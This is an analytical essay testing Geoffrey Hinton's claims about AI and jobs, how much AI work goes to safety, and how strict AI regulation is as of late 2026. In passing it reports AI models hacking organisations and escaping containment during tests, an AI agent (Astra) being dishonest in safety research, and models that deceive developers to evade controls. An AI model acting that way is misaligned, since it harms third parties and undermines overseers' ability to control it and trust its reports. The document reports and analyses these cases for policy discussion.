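Employers created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. It was widest in jobs where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where they use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

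The three economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Among the youngest workers, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 percentage points. It fell to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for the share of people in each occupation with degrees, and to 8 when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, which is small enough that chance could explain it. But AI is especially good at the kind of work graduates do, so adjusting for education may remove some of AI's own effect. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which makes AI a more likely cause than it seemed a year ago.

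French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Total employment did not clearly differ between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. Employers in both countries seem to be using AI to avoid filling vacancies, which is cheaper and draws less attention than laying people off.

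If young people were failing to find any work, their unemployment rate should have risen. In 2025 the US senator Mark Warner warned that it could reach 25 per cent among recent graduates within two or three years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in the government's household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates start looking for jobs. They found no jump compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

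Both American studies can be right. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a warehouse job lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than the payroll records do, so it could miss a modest increase. But ADP's clients are unusually large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

AI may slow wage growth even where it doesn't reduce employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found that real wages grew more slowly where people used AI most, with the largest effect on the lowest-paid. It detected no effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found changes in employment but not in base pay. The Apollo paper's data end in 2025 and don't separate out young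 workers, so its results could hide a fall in their employment, but the disagreement about pay is harder to explain.

Studies of the whole economy have found little effect on jobs so far. Punongbayan cites two reviews from June 2026: Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and American employment, and the International Labour Organization found only limited displacement. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that summer, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3 per cent amounts to fewer than 40 people, and workers don't always know why they lost their jobs. People who were never hired can't be sure AI was the reason either, though payroll records suggest it has affected them most.

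The newest American figures are ambiguous too. The country lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected employers to add more than 90,000. But unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. One economist told Carbonaro that an ageing workforce and less immigration mean the country needs fewer new jobs to keep everyone employed. Unemployment can therefore stay low while employers create almost no jobs, which makes it a poor indicator of displacement by AI.

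Hinton expected more than this. In December 2025 he told CNN that in 2026 AI would have the ability "to replace many, many jobs" beyond call centres (Ma, 2025). He based this on how fast AI was improving. *A Stark Warning* (Alleyne, 2025) quotes him saying that the length of the tasks it can do doubles about every seven months. Strictly, he predicted what AI would be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs, though he has confused the two before.

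### What Hinton got wrong about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. He added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

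Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had increased its number of radiologists by 55 per cent since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology that year. If medical schools had taken his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their results.

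Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This fairly describes his technical forecast. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, AI-supported mammogram screening found at least as many cancers as screening without AI and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. His explanation is less convincing for his advice to stop training radiologists, which was a claim about the whole job.

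Reading images takes up only part of that job. One study of three hospitals put it at 36 per cent of radiologists' time, with the rest going to tasks such as supervising scans, performing procedures and talking to other doctors. Even an AI that did all the reading would raise each radiologist's productivity by a factor of only

1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.6

and a 56 per cent increase in scans would keep everyone busy. By his own argument in Geneva, health care can absorb increases like that. In 2016 he assumed that the world needed a fixed amount of radiology, and he seems to have learned from the mistake.

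A call-centre agent's job is much closer to a single task than a radiologist's, and a wrong answer about a refund does less harm than a missed tumour, so the reasons Hinton was wrong about radiologists are less likely to apply to call centres. But he tends to move too quickly from what a machine can do to what employers will do with it, and his dates for job losses deserve more scepticism than his judgement of the technology.

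### Whether AI would take the new jobs too

People who lose work to machines have usually found new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs in categories that did not exist in 1940. Hinton accepts that AI will create jobs, but *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) reports that he told Senator Bernie Sanders in 2025 that he did not expect nearly as many as it would eliminate. He argued that one of the main ways for technology companies to earn back the roughly $1 trillion they are investing is to sell AI that does workers' jobs for much less, so they are "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers". He may be right about their plans, but such investments can fail, and companies also make money from tools that help workers.

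His Geneva claim about superintelligence goes further, because a machine that can do any intellectual job can also do any new ones. The standard reply comes from David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which he used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even if its partner is better at making everything. The gain depends on what each side gives up by doing a task.

Suppose an hour of computing can produce either $1,000 worth of drug research or 20 legal letters. A person can write two letters an hour and can't design drugs. Each letter the AI writes uses computing that could have produced $50 worth of research, so a client saves money by hiring the person at any price below $50 a letter. The person can therefore earn almost $100 an hour, even though the AI writes letters ten times faster.

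The example works because computing is scarce. In general, the most that anyone will pay the person per hour is

w = c × h ÷ a

where c is the value of an hour of computing in its best other use, and h and a are the numbers of letters that the person and the AI can write in an hour. If companies build so many data centres that a spare hour of computing is worth only the $1 it costs to run, the limit falls to

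$1 × 2 ÷ 20 = $0.10

an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in letters, but can't live on the pay. Horses went through something similar. They could still pull carts after the lorry arrived, but their work was soon worth less than their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

Economists who study this case largely agree about what would happen in the limit, where computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale concludes that wages would settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and workers' share of total income would shrink towards zero. Hinton's remark that AI would be "a cheaper way" to do the new jobs is a rough version of this result. People could still find work, but it might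 pay very little.

One good objection is that people could go on trading with each other and earn no less than before, whatever the machines can do. But they would need land, energy and materials, and the owners of AI might outbid them. Another good objection is that customers sometimes want a person. In a 2024 survey of Indian consumers mentioned by Inside Retail, 78 per cent preferred online shops that offered human support. People also watch human chess players, although computers have been better for decades. Jobs of that kind would survive even superintelligence, because the customer is paying for a human. Nobody knows whether there would be enough of these jobs to employ billions of people, or how many customers would pay extra for a person once the AI was much cheaper and just as pleasant.

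All of this assumes that superintelligence arrives, and forecasts of when it might arrive differ by decades. Restrepo's result also describes the end of a long process. Until then, scarce computing power could keep wages high in many occupations. Robots would also have to improve a great deal before the same reasoning applied to plumbing, a trade Hinton often recommends.

Even if wages did collapse, total income would hold up because the machines would be producing more than people ever had, but that income would go to whoever owned them. Hinton told the BBC in 2024 that he had advised the British government to adopt a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, because he expected the rich to get most of the gains from AI. Britain might be able to tax those gains, but the Philippines would find it much harder, since most of the companies that could replace its call-centre workers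 are in other countries.

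## Is only one per cent of AI work spent on safety?

Hinton's estimate of "maybe one percent" is close if spending on AI safety is compared with spending on data centres, but too low by other measures. In 2026 safety accounted for about 8 per cent of the papers at leading machine-learning conferences, about 3 per cent of the staff at four leading laboratories, and about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for research in one week of July. All these figures include some work that has little to do with Hinton's main worry, keeping control of systems more intelligent than people.

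### Papers

Researchers at Georgetown University found that safety made up 2 per cent of AI research, according to Semafor. Among 172,621 papers by American authors, the share was 5 per cent, but those papers date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

A newer count covers every paper accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified 55,794 papers by subject from their titles and abstracts. Safety's share was 0.3 per cent in 2019, 1.0 per cent in 2022 and 8.3 per cent in 2026 (999 of 11,979 papers). The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which came too late in the year to be counted. If Hinton was referring to papers, his figure was right for 2022 but is now far too low.

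Papers are a poor guide to what happens inside companies, though. Frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their models more capable, so safety looks like a larger part of their work than it is. But a lot of safety research appears only on blogs, not at conferences. A student's project counts the same as an experiment costing millions. More than a quarter of the safety papers were about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Only nine in eight years were mainly about "control", ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it is trying to.

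### Staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four laboratories, or 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. The 11,000 include salespeople and lawyers. If only a third of the employees did research or engineering, safety staff would amount to about 10 per cent of that group.

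Olson had to estimate because the companies don't publish the numbers. The Future of Life Institute asked developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams but gave no headcount. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+".

### Computing power

For frontier developers, computing power is probably the best measure, since it is one of their largest costs and limits how many experiments they can run. Anthropic published a figure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took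 about 12 per cent, and some of that may also have been safety work.

The 6 per cent leaves out the computing that serves customers. If research took 70 per cent of all Anthropic's computing, safety's share of the total would be

0.06 × 0.70 ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent. One week may also be unusual, because a single large training run can shrink everything else. Anthropic decided for itself what to count as safety, but it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published anything comparable.

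### What one per cent of the money would be

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That comes to $740 billion, and 1 per cent of it is $7.4 billion.

Philanthropies spend much less than that. The main funders of AI safety gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and will probably give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. These rough estimates count some money twice, when one funder gives through another, and include policy work and training courses as well as research. Funders can also announce much more than reaches safety researchers in a given year. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", but only about $250 million of that is likely to go to AI safety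 in 2026.

Governments spend even less. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has the largest budget of any such institute, receives about £66 million a year. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. Together, the three institutes cost a little over $100 million a year.

No leading company publishes what it spends on safety, but Anthropic's figures allow a guess. R&D World puts its research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. If money follows computing power and the second half of the year is like the first, Anthropic's safety work costs

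0.06 × $9.74 billion × 2 ≈ $1.2 billion

a year. Adding philanthropies and governments gives $3.1 billion, or 0.4 per cent of the four companies' capital spending. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spent as much as Anthropic, the total would be $5.5 billion, or 0.7 per cent. So by this measure Hinton was, if anything, slightly generous.

But capital spending is a poor base for measuring the share spent on safety. The research group Epoch AI points out that frontier laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI computing power. The rest runs advertising systems, cloud services and other companies' models. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four companies, because they mostly rent their computers. A data centre also lasts many years, while a researcher's salary covers one year of work. It makes more sense to compare a company's safety work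 with its own research, which gives 6 per cent for Anthropic rather than a fraction of 1 per cent.

### What counts as safety research

A model that follows instructions and admits its mistakes is both safer and easier to sell. A company that wanted to look responsible could therefore raise its reported safety share a good deal by relabelling product work. The Future of Life Institute asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking tricks that make chatbots break their rules, from longer-term research, such as building deliberately misaligned models to study them. Z.ai put its whole team under product safety.

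In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield look for a definition that would hold up even if companies tried to cheat. They accept that nobody can say exactly which work ends up making models more capable. Because they want to limit the computing that goes into making AI more powerful, they would rather classify harmless work as capabilities research than let capabilities research pass as safety. Anthropic's 6 per cent would probably shrink under that rule.

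Monitoring is another hard case. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost of its new monitoring system on to customers, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's president has testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If the system covered a tenth of that, its 20 per cent overhead would cost

0.1 × $50 billion × 0.2 = $1 billion

a year, nearly as much as the estimate for all of Anthropic's safety work. The same goes for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, whose computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to experts who spoke to Fortune (2026). This work does make AI safer. But it is closer to hiring guards than to research, since it doesn't teach anybody how to build a model that needs less guarding.

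Hinton seems to have the narrower kind of work in mind. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he wanted companies to study how a more intelligent AI might escape human control. If he meant only that in Geneva, 1 per cent is more believable, though nobody has measured it.

### What became of OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far, spread over four years. The team never got it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work, who said that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its use never came close to 20 per cent. One of them disputed the others' view that the shortage got worse after Sam Altman's brief removal as chief executive that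 November, and said the team had lacked computing power from the start.

The team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but had to give up more ambitious ideas. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman replied that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and that they would put more weight on testing the models under development than on theories about future ones.

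The promise was also much smaller than it sounded. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent, or perhaps almost nothing until the last year. Whichever it was, the 20 per cent referred to what OpenAI had in July 2023, and its data-centre capacity then roughly tripled every year until 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. On the generous reading, the team's share of the company's computing after two years would have been

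20% ÷ 3² ≈ 2.2%

and on the other, 5% ÷ 9, or about 0.6 per cent. OpenAI could have kept its word and still ended up near Hinton's figure.

Holding a company to such a promise requires knowing how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs, with the chip-hours, type of work and model involved, and publish totals from the log. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to police a large shift of computing away from capabilities research, but might not be accurate enough to confirm a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

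### Whether a third is the right target

Hinton's target has varied. In May 2023 he wanted developers to put "comparable resources" into safety, as Fortune (2023) reported, which suggests nearly half. Later that year he signed an open letter asking companies to spend at least a third of their AI budgets on safety and ethics, according to The Logic. By June 2024 he was asking for 20 to 30 per cent of their computing power, and in 2025 for about a third of it, as TechSpot reported. He has never shown how he arrived at these numbers. They are best read as a demand for far more resources for safety. Even the lowest is more than three times Anthropic's share.

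A third of OpenAI's computing budget would be almost $17 billion, or more than $80 million for each of its roughly 200 safety staff. They might struggle to use that much well. Leike's team was clearly short of chips, but with enough chips, safety research would eventually be limited by a lack of people and good ideas. AI agents could do some of the work if they did it honestly, but OpenAI's Astra was not always honest when doing safety research.

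Shares also have the weakness of measuring effort rather than results. A company can devote a third of its computing to safety and learn nothing useful. Requiring proof that a model is safe would be better, but nobody can reliably produce such proof for a very capable model. Until someone can, a share has the advantage of growing automatically with the company's budget, and an outsider could at least try to check it.

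*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the chance of catastrophe depends on the way a laboratory divides its computing between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, what safety researchers learn lowers the danger from every later AI system, so starting early helps. In the main version, moving computing from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

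The 75 and 25 per cent figures are assumptions, as is how productive safety research is, so the model can't measure how dangerous AI is and is more useful for comparing rules. Gan finds that a laboratory loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. The exception is when safety work also makes models more capable, which it often does in practice.

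A forum post, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, would tie the share to how capable the models are. ECI is Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post assumes, very roughly, that danger doubles with every five points. If so, models would be about

2^((205 − 169) ÷ 5) ≈ 150

times as dangerous as Astra by the time companies had to reach 25 per cent. A company that waited until then would have left it late, particularly if safety research takes years to pay off.

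The 25 per cent figure comes from nuclear power, where, according to the post, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost or more. This is weak support, because a thick concrete building around a reactor is a safety feature of a finished product, not research, and engineers can't easily separate the cost of safety from the rest of the reactor's cost. The drug industry is a closer parallel. American drug companies spend about half of their research budgets on trials in people, though the trials test whether a drug works as well as whether it is safe. No law requires them to spend half, but they can't sell a drug without the trial results.

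## What would strict regulation consist of, and how much of it exists?

Going by Hinton's other statements, strict regulation would include compulsory safety tests, proof that a frontier model is safe before its release, and an international body to set standards for containing dangerous models. Parts of this exist. The EU can inspect frontier models and fine their developers. California requires safety plans and accident reports, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The US government can in practice delay a release. But no law in force requires developers to prove that people can keep control of a model, and no global body has authority over any AI company.

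### What Hinton has asked for

Hinton's most detailed programme dates from October 2023, when he, Bengio and 22 other experts published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They wanted governments to register the most capable models, monitor the use of supercomputers, protect whistleblowers and make companies report accidents. They also thought governments should be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally dangerous models.

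In 2024 Hinton supported a California bill, SB 1047, that would have put some of this into law. Developers of the most expensive models would have needed a way to shut them down completely, and the state could have sued over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. That month, according to Fortune (2024), Hinton also backed a proposal for global AI safety and verification funds, through which governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for independent research into better technical checks on AI.

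A year later, in October 2025, he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted by CyberScoop. This is the strictest policy he has endorsed, though it would not restrict less capable AI.

In October 2026, Hinton backed a proposal to treat frontier models like new drugs, which would require companies to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Most existing rules let a company release a model unless somebody finds a danger. The difference matters when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was when METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low but could not confidently rule out misalignment. A regulator that required proof of safety might have blocked those models, which would have been allowed under a rule requiring proof of danger.

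### What the scientists' letter proposes

On 13 October 2026 Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The best-known incident behind the letter was the break-in at Hugging Face. paNOW's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists others from tests at rival companies: Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini three companies and a Meta model one. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the drafters had first talked with people in both AI and computer security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

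The signatories want everyone who develops or tests such models to improve containment immediately, if necessary by "airgapping" the models. An airgapped computer has no connection to the internet, so a model that breaks out of its test program can't reach anybody else's machines. The signatories also want an international body to standardise good practice and keep a register of every containment failure. Companies would report their failures to this body, and the reports would eventually become public so that others could learn from them.

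According to CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*, the scientists regard the failures so far as "irresponsible" negligence by ordinary cybersecurity standards and think more robust procedures could have prevented them. LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The two sides therefore largely agree about what went wrong but disagree about how much worse the same carelessness could be with a more capable model.

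Testers of an airgapped model have to build an imitation of the internet for it to attack. Airgapping protects outsiders only until the company connects the model to its customers, so the letter's proposal is much narrower than the drug-style approval Hinton backed the same month.

News headlines called the new body a "regulator" that would "enforce" standards, but none of the reports mentions inspectors or a power to impose fines. It sounds more like aviation, where a UN agency sets standards and collects accident reports while each country polices its own airlines. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a stronger body to his counterparts in the G7 group of rich democracies. According to Nichols, his "technology stability board" would collect reports and also regulate the testing and release of models.

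Many people inside the industry also want more than a register. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that in September more than 100 experts signed a letter for independent oversight of the companies. The signatories included Canada's "Godfather of AI", a nickname the press gives to both Hinton and Bengio.

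### The EU's AI Act

The EU has the most demanding general law on frontier models. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. These companies must document their models, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

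These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could have to pay €1.5 billion.

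The law also covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states accepted the new dates in May 2026. The delay mostly affects the rules that address Hinton's complaints about commercial products, because the duties on frontier models kept their original timetable.

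Four days before the scientists published their letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. She may be right about models on the market, but the summer's break-ins happened during testing, and the law exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue this exemption puts such incidents outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission nevertheless planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

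### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a milder successor to the bill Newsom vetoed. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

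Public Citizen, an American consumer group, wrote to Congress in July that companies were testing frontier models without legally enforceable standards for safety or containment. Its *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26* (2026) slightly overstates the problem, because California can penalise a company for breaking its own published plan. But the company writes that plan, so the law poses little risk, other than embarrassment, to a developer that promises little.

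The definition of an incident leaves another gap, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so it probably did not qualify on that ground. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. The register the scientists want would record every containment failure.

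California's computing threshold is also becoming outdated. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is too few to meet California's definition of a frontier model, so Anthropic may not have to report on them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of them. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definition every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

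New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

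Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. This is the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can discover that a company has ignored its own safety plan, while California officials might learn this only from a whistleblower.

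State fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. If hiding an accident would save such a company a large contract, the fine alone won't deter it. The companies probably worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity, and the published plans and reports are useful evidence for both.

### Washington's voluntary system

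The strictest American control over frontier models has the least legal basis. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that disclaims any licensing requirement and sets up a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

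An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a *De Facto AI Model Licensing System* in its title. Nineteen days without its two best models probably cost Anthropic far more than any fine a state could impose, so companies have good reason to volunteer. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without published criteria, a company can't prepare for the test or easily challenge the result in court. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials held up a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed the president.

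On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a separate safety accord at the White House. They agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

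The White House has since put more pressure on the companies. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that it had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they comply, American companies will have outside auditors about a year before Illinois requires them, but a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

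### The three bills before Congress

Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). They differ mainly in who tests the models and what a model has to achieve.

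| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Approval before each release | Compliance with government safety standards |
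| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator could set them |
| Republican support | None in the revised version | None | One sponsor |

The FRONTIER Act has changed substantially since July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original with Trahan and others and wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it, but Trahan has said she and Obernolte are still talking.

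Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to the drug-style approval that Hinton supports, and would give a legal basis to what the administration already does informally. The SAFE AI Act goes further in some respects. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before its release, which matters because the summer's escapes happened before release. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

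In September a coalition of safety and consumer groups sent the Senate a list of minimum requirements, which ARI (2026), one of the signatories, published. They wanted binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act does not meet the requirement for binding standards. The SAFE AI Act meets the requirements best, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would not apply until the middle of 2028.

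Passage that soon is very unlikely. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will control the new Congress, which helps because most of the sponsors are Democrats. But Trump can veto a bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

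### China's rules

China has regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and public generative AI services since August 2023. A company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment. It must also keep the chatbot from producing forbidden content, including anything that undermines the state. The regulator can order changes or suspend the service. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

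These rules are strict in that officials can block a product before its release. But they mainly govern what chatbots tell users, and the generative AI rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore comply with all of them while building a system that nobody could control.

### The UN's work and the Paris Call

The UN has set up two bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the evidence. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The General Assembly asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it. In its first report, the panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN meetings.

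The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where governments, companies and campaigners met to compare approaches. Guterres gave participants four priorities: safety, red lines (uses or abilities that no one should permit), capacity and transparency. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI has great promise but wide-ranging implications; countries remain divided by infrastructure, computing power and skills; everyone must protect human rights, and children in particular; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

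None of these four points mentions red lines, compulsory tests or loss of control. The countries at the Dialogue came closer to agreeing on the Digital World Conference's concerns than on Hinton's. This is understandable, since almost any government can support more investment in computing, but a red line could stop its companies from selling a product.

Guterres went further on 23 November, when he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The secretary-general can't make any country negotiate. The UN's treaty on nuclear non-proliferation took about three years of serious negotiation, and Washington and Moscow drafted it jointly.

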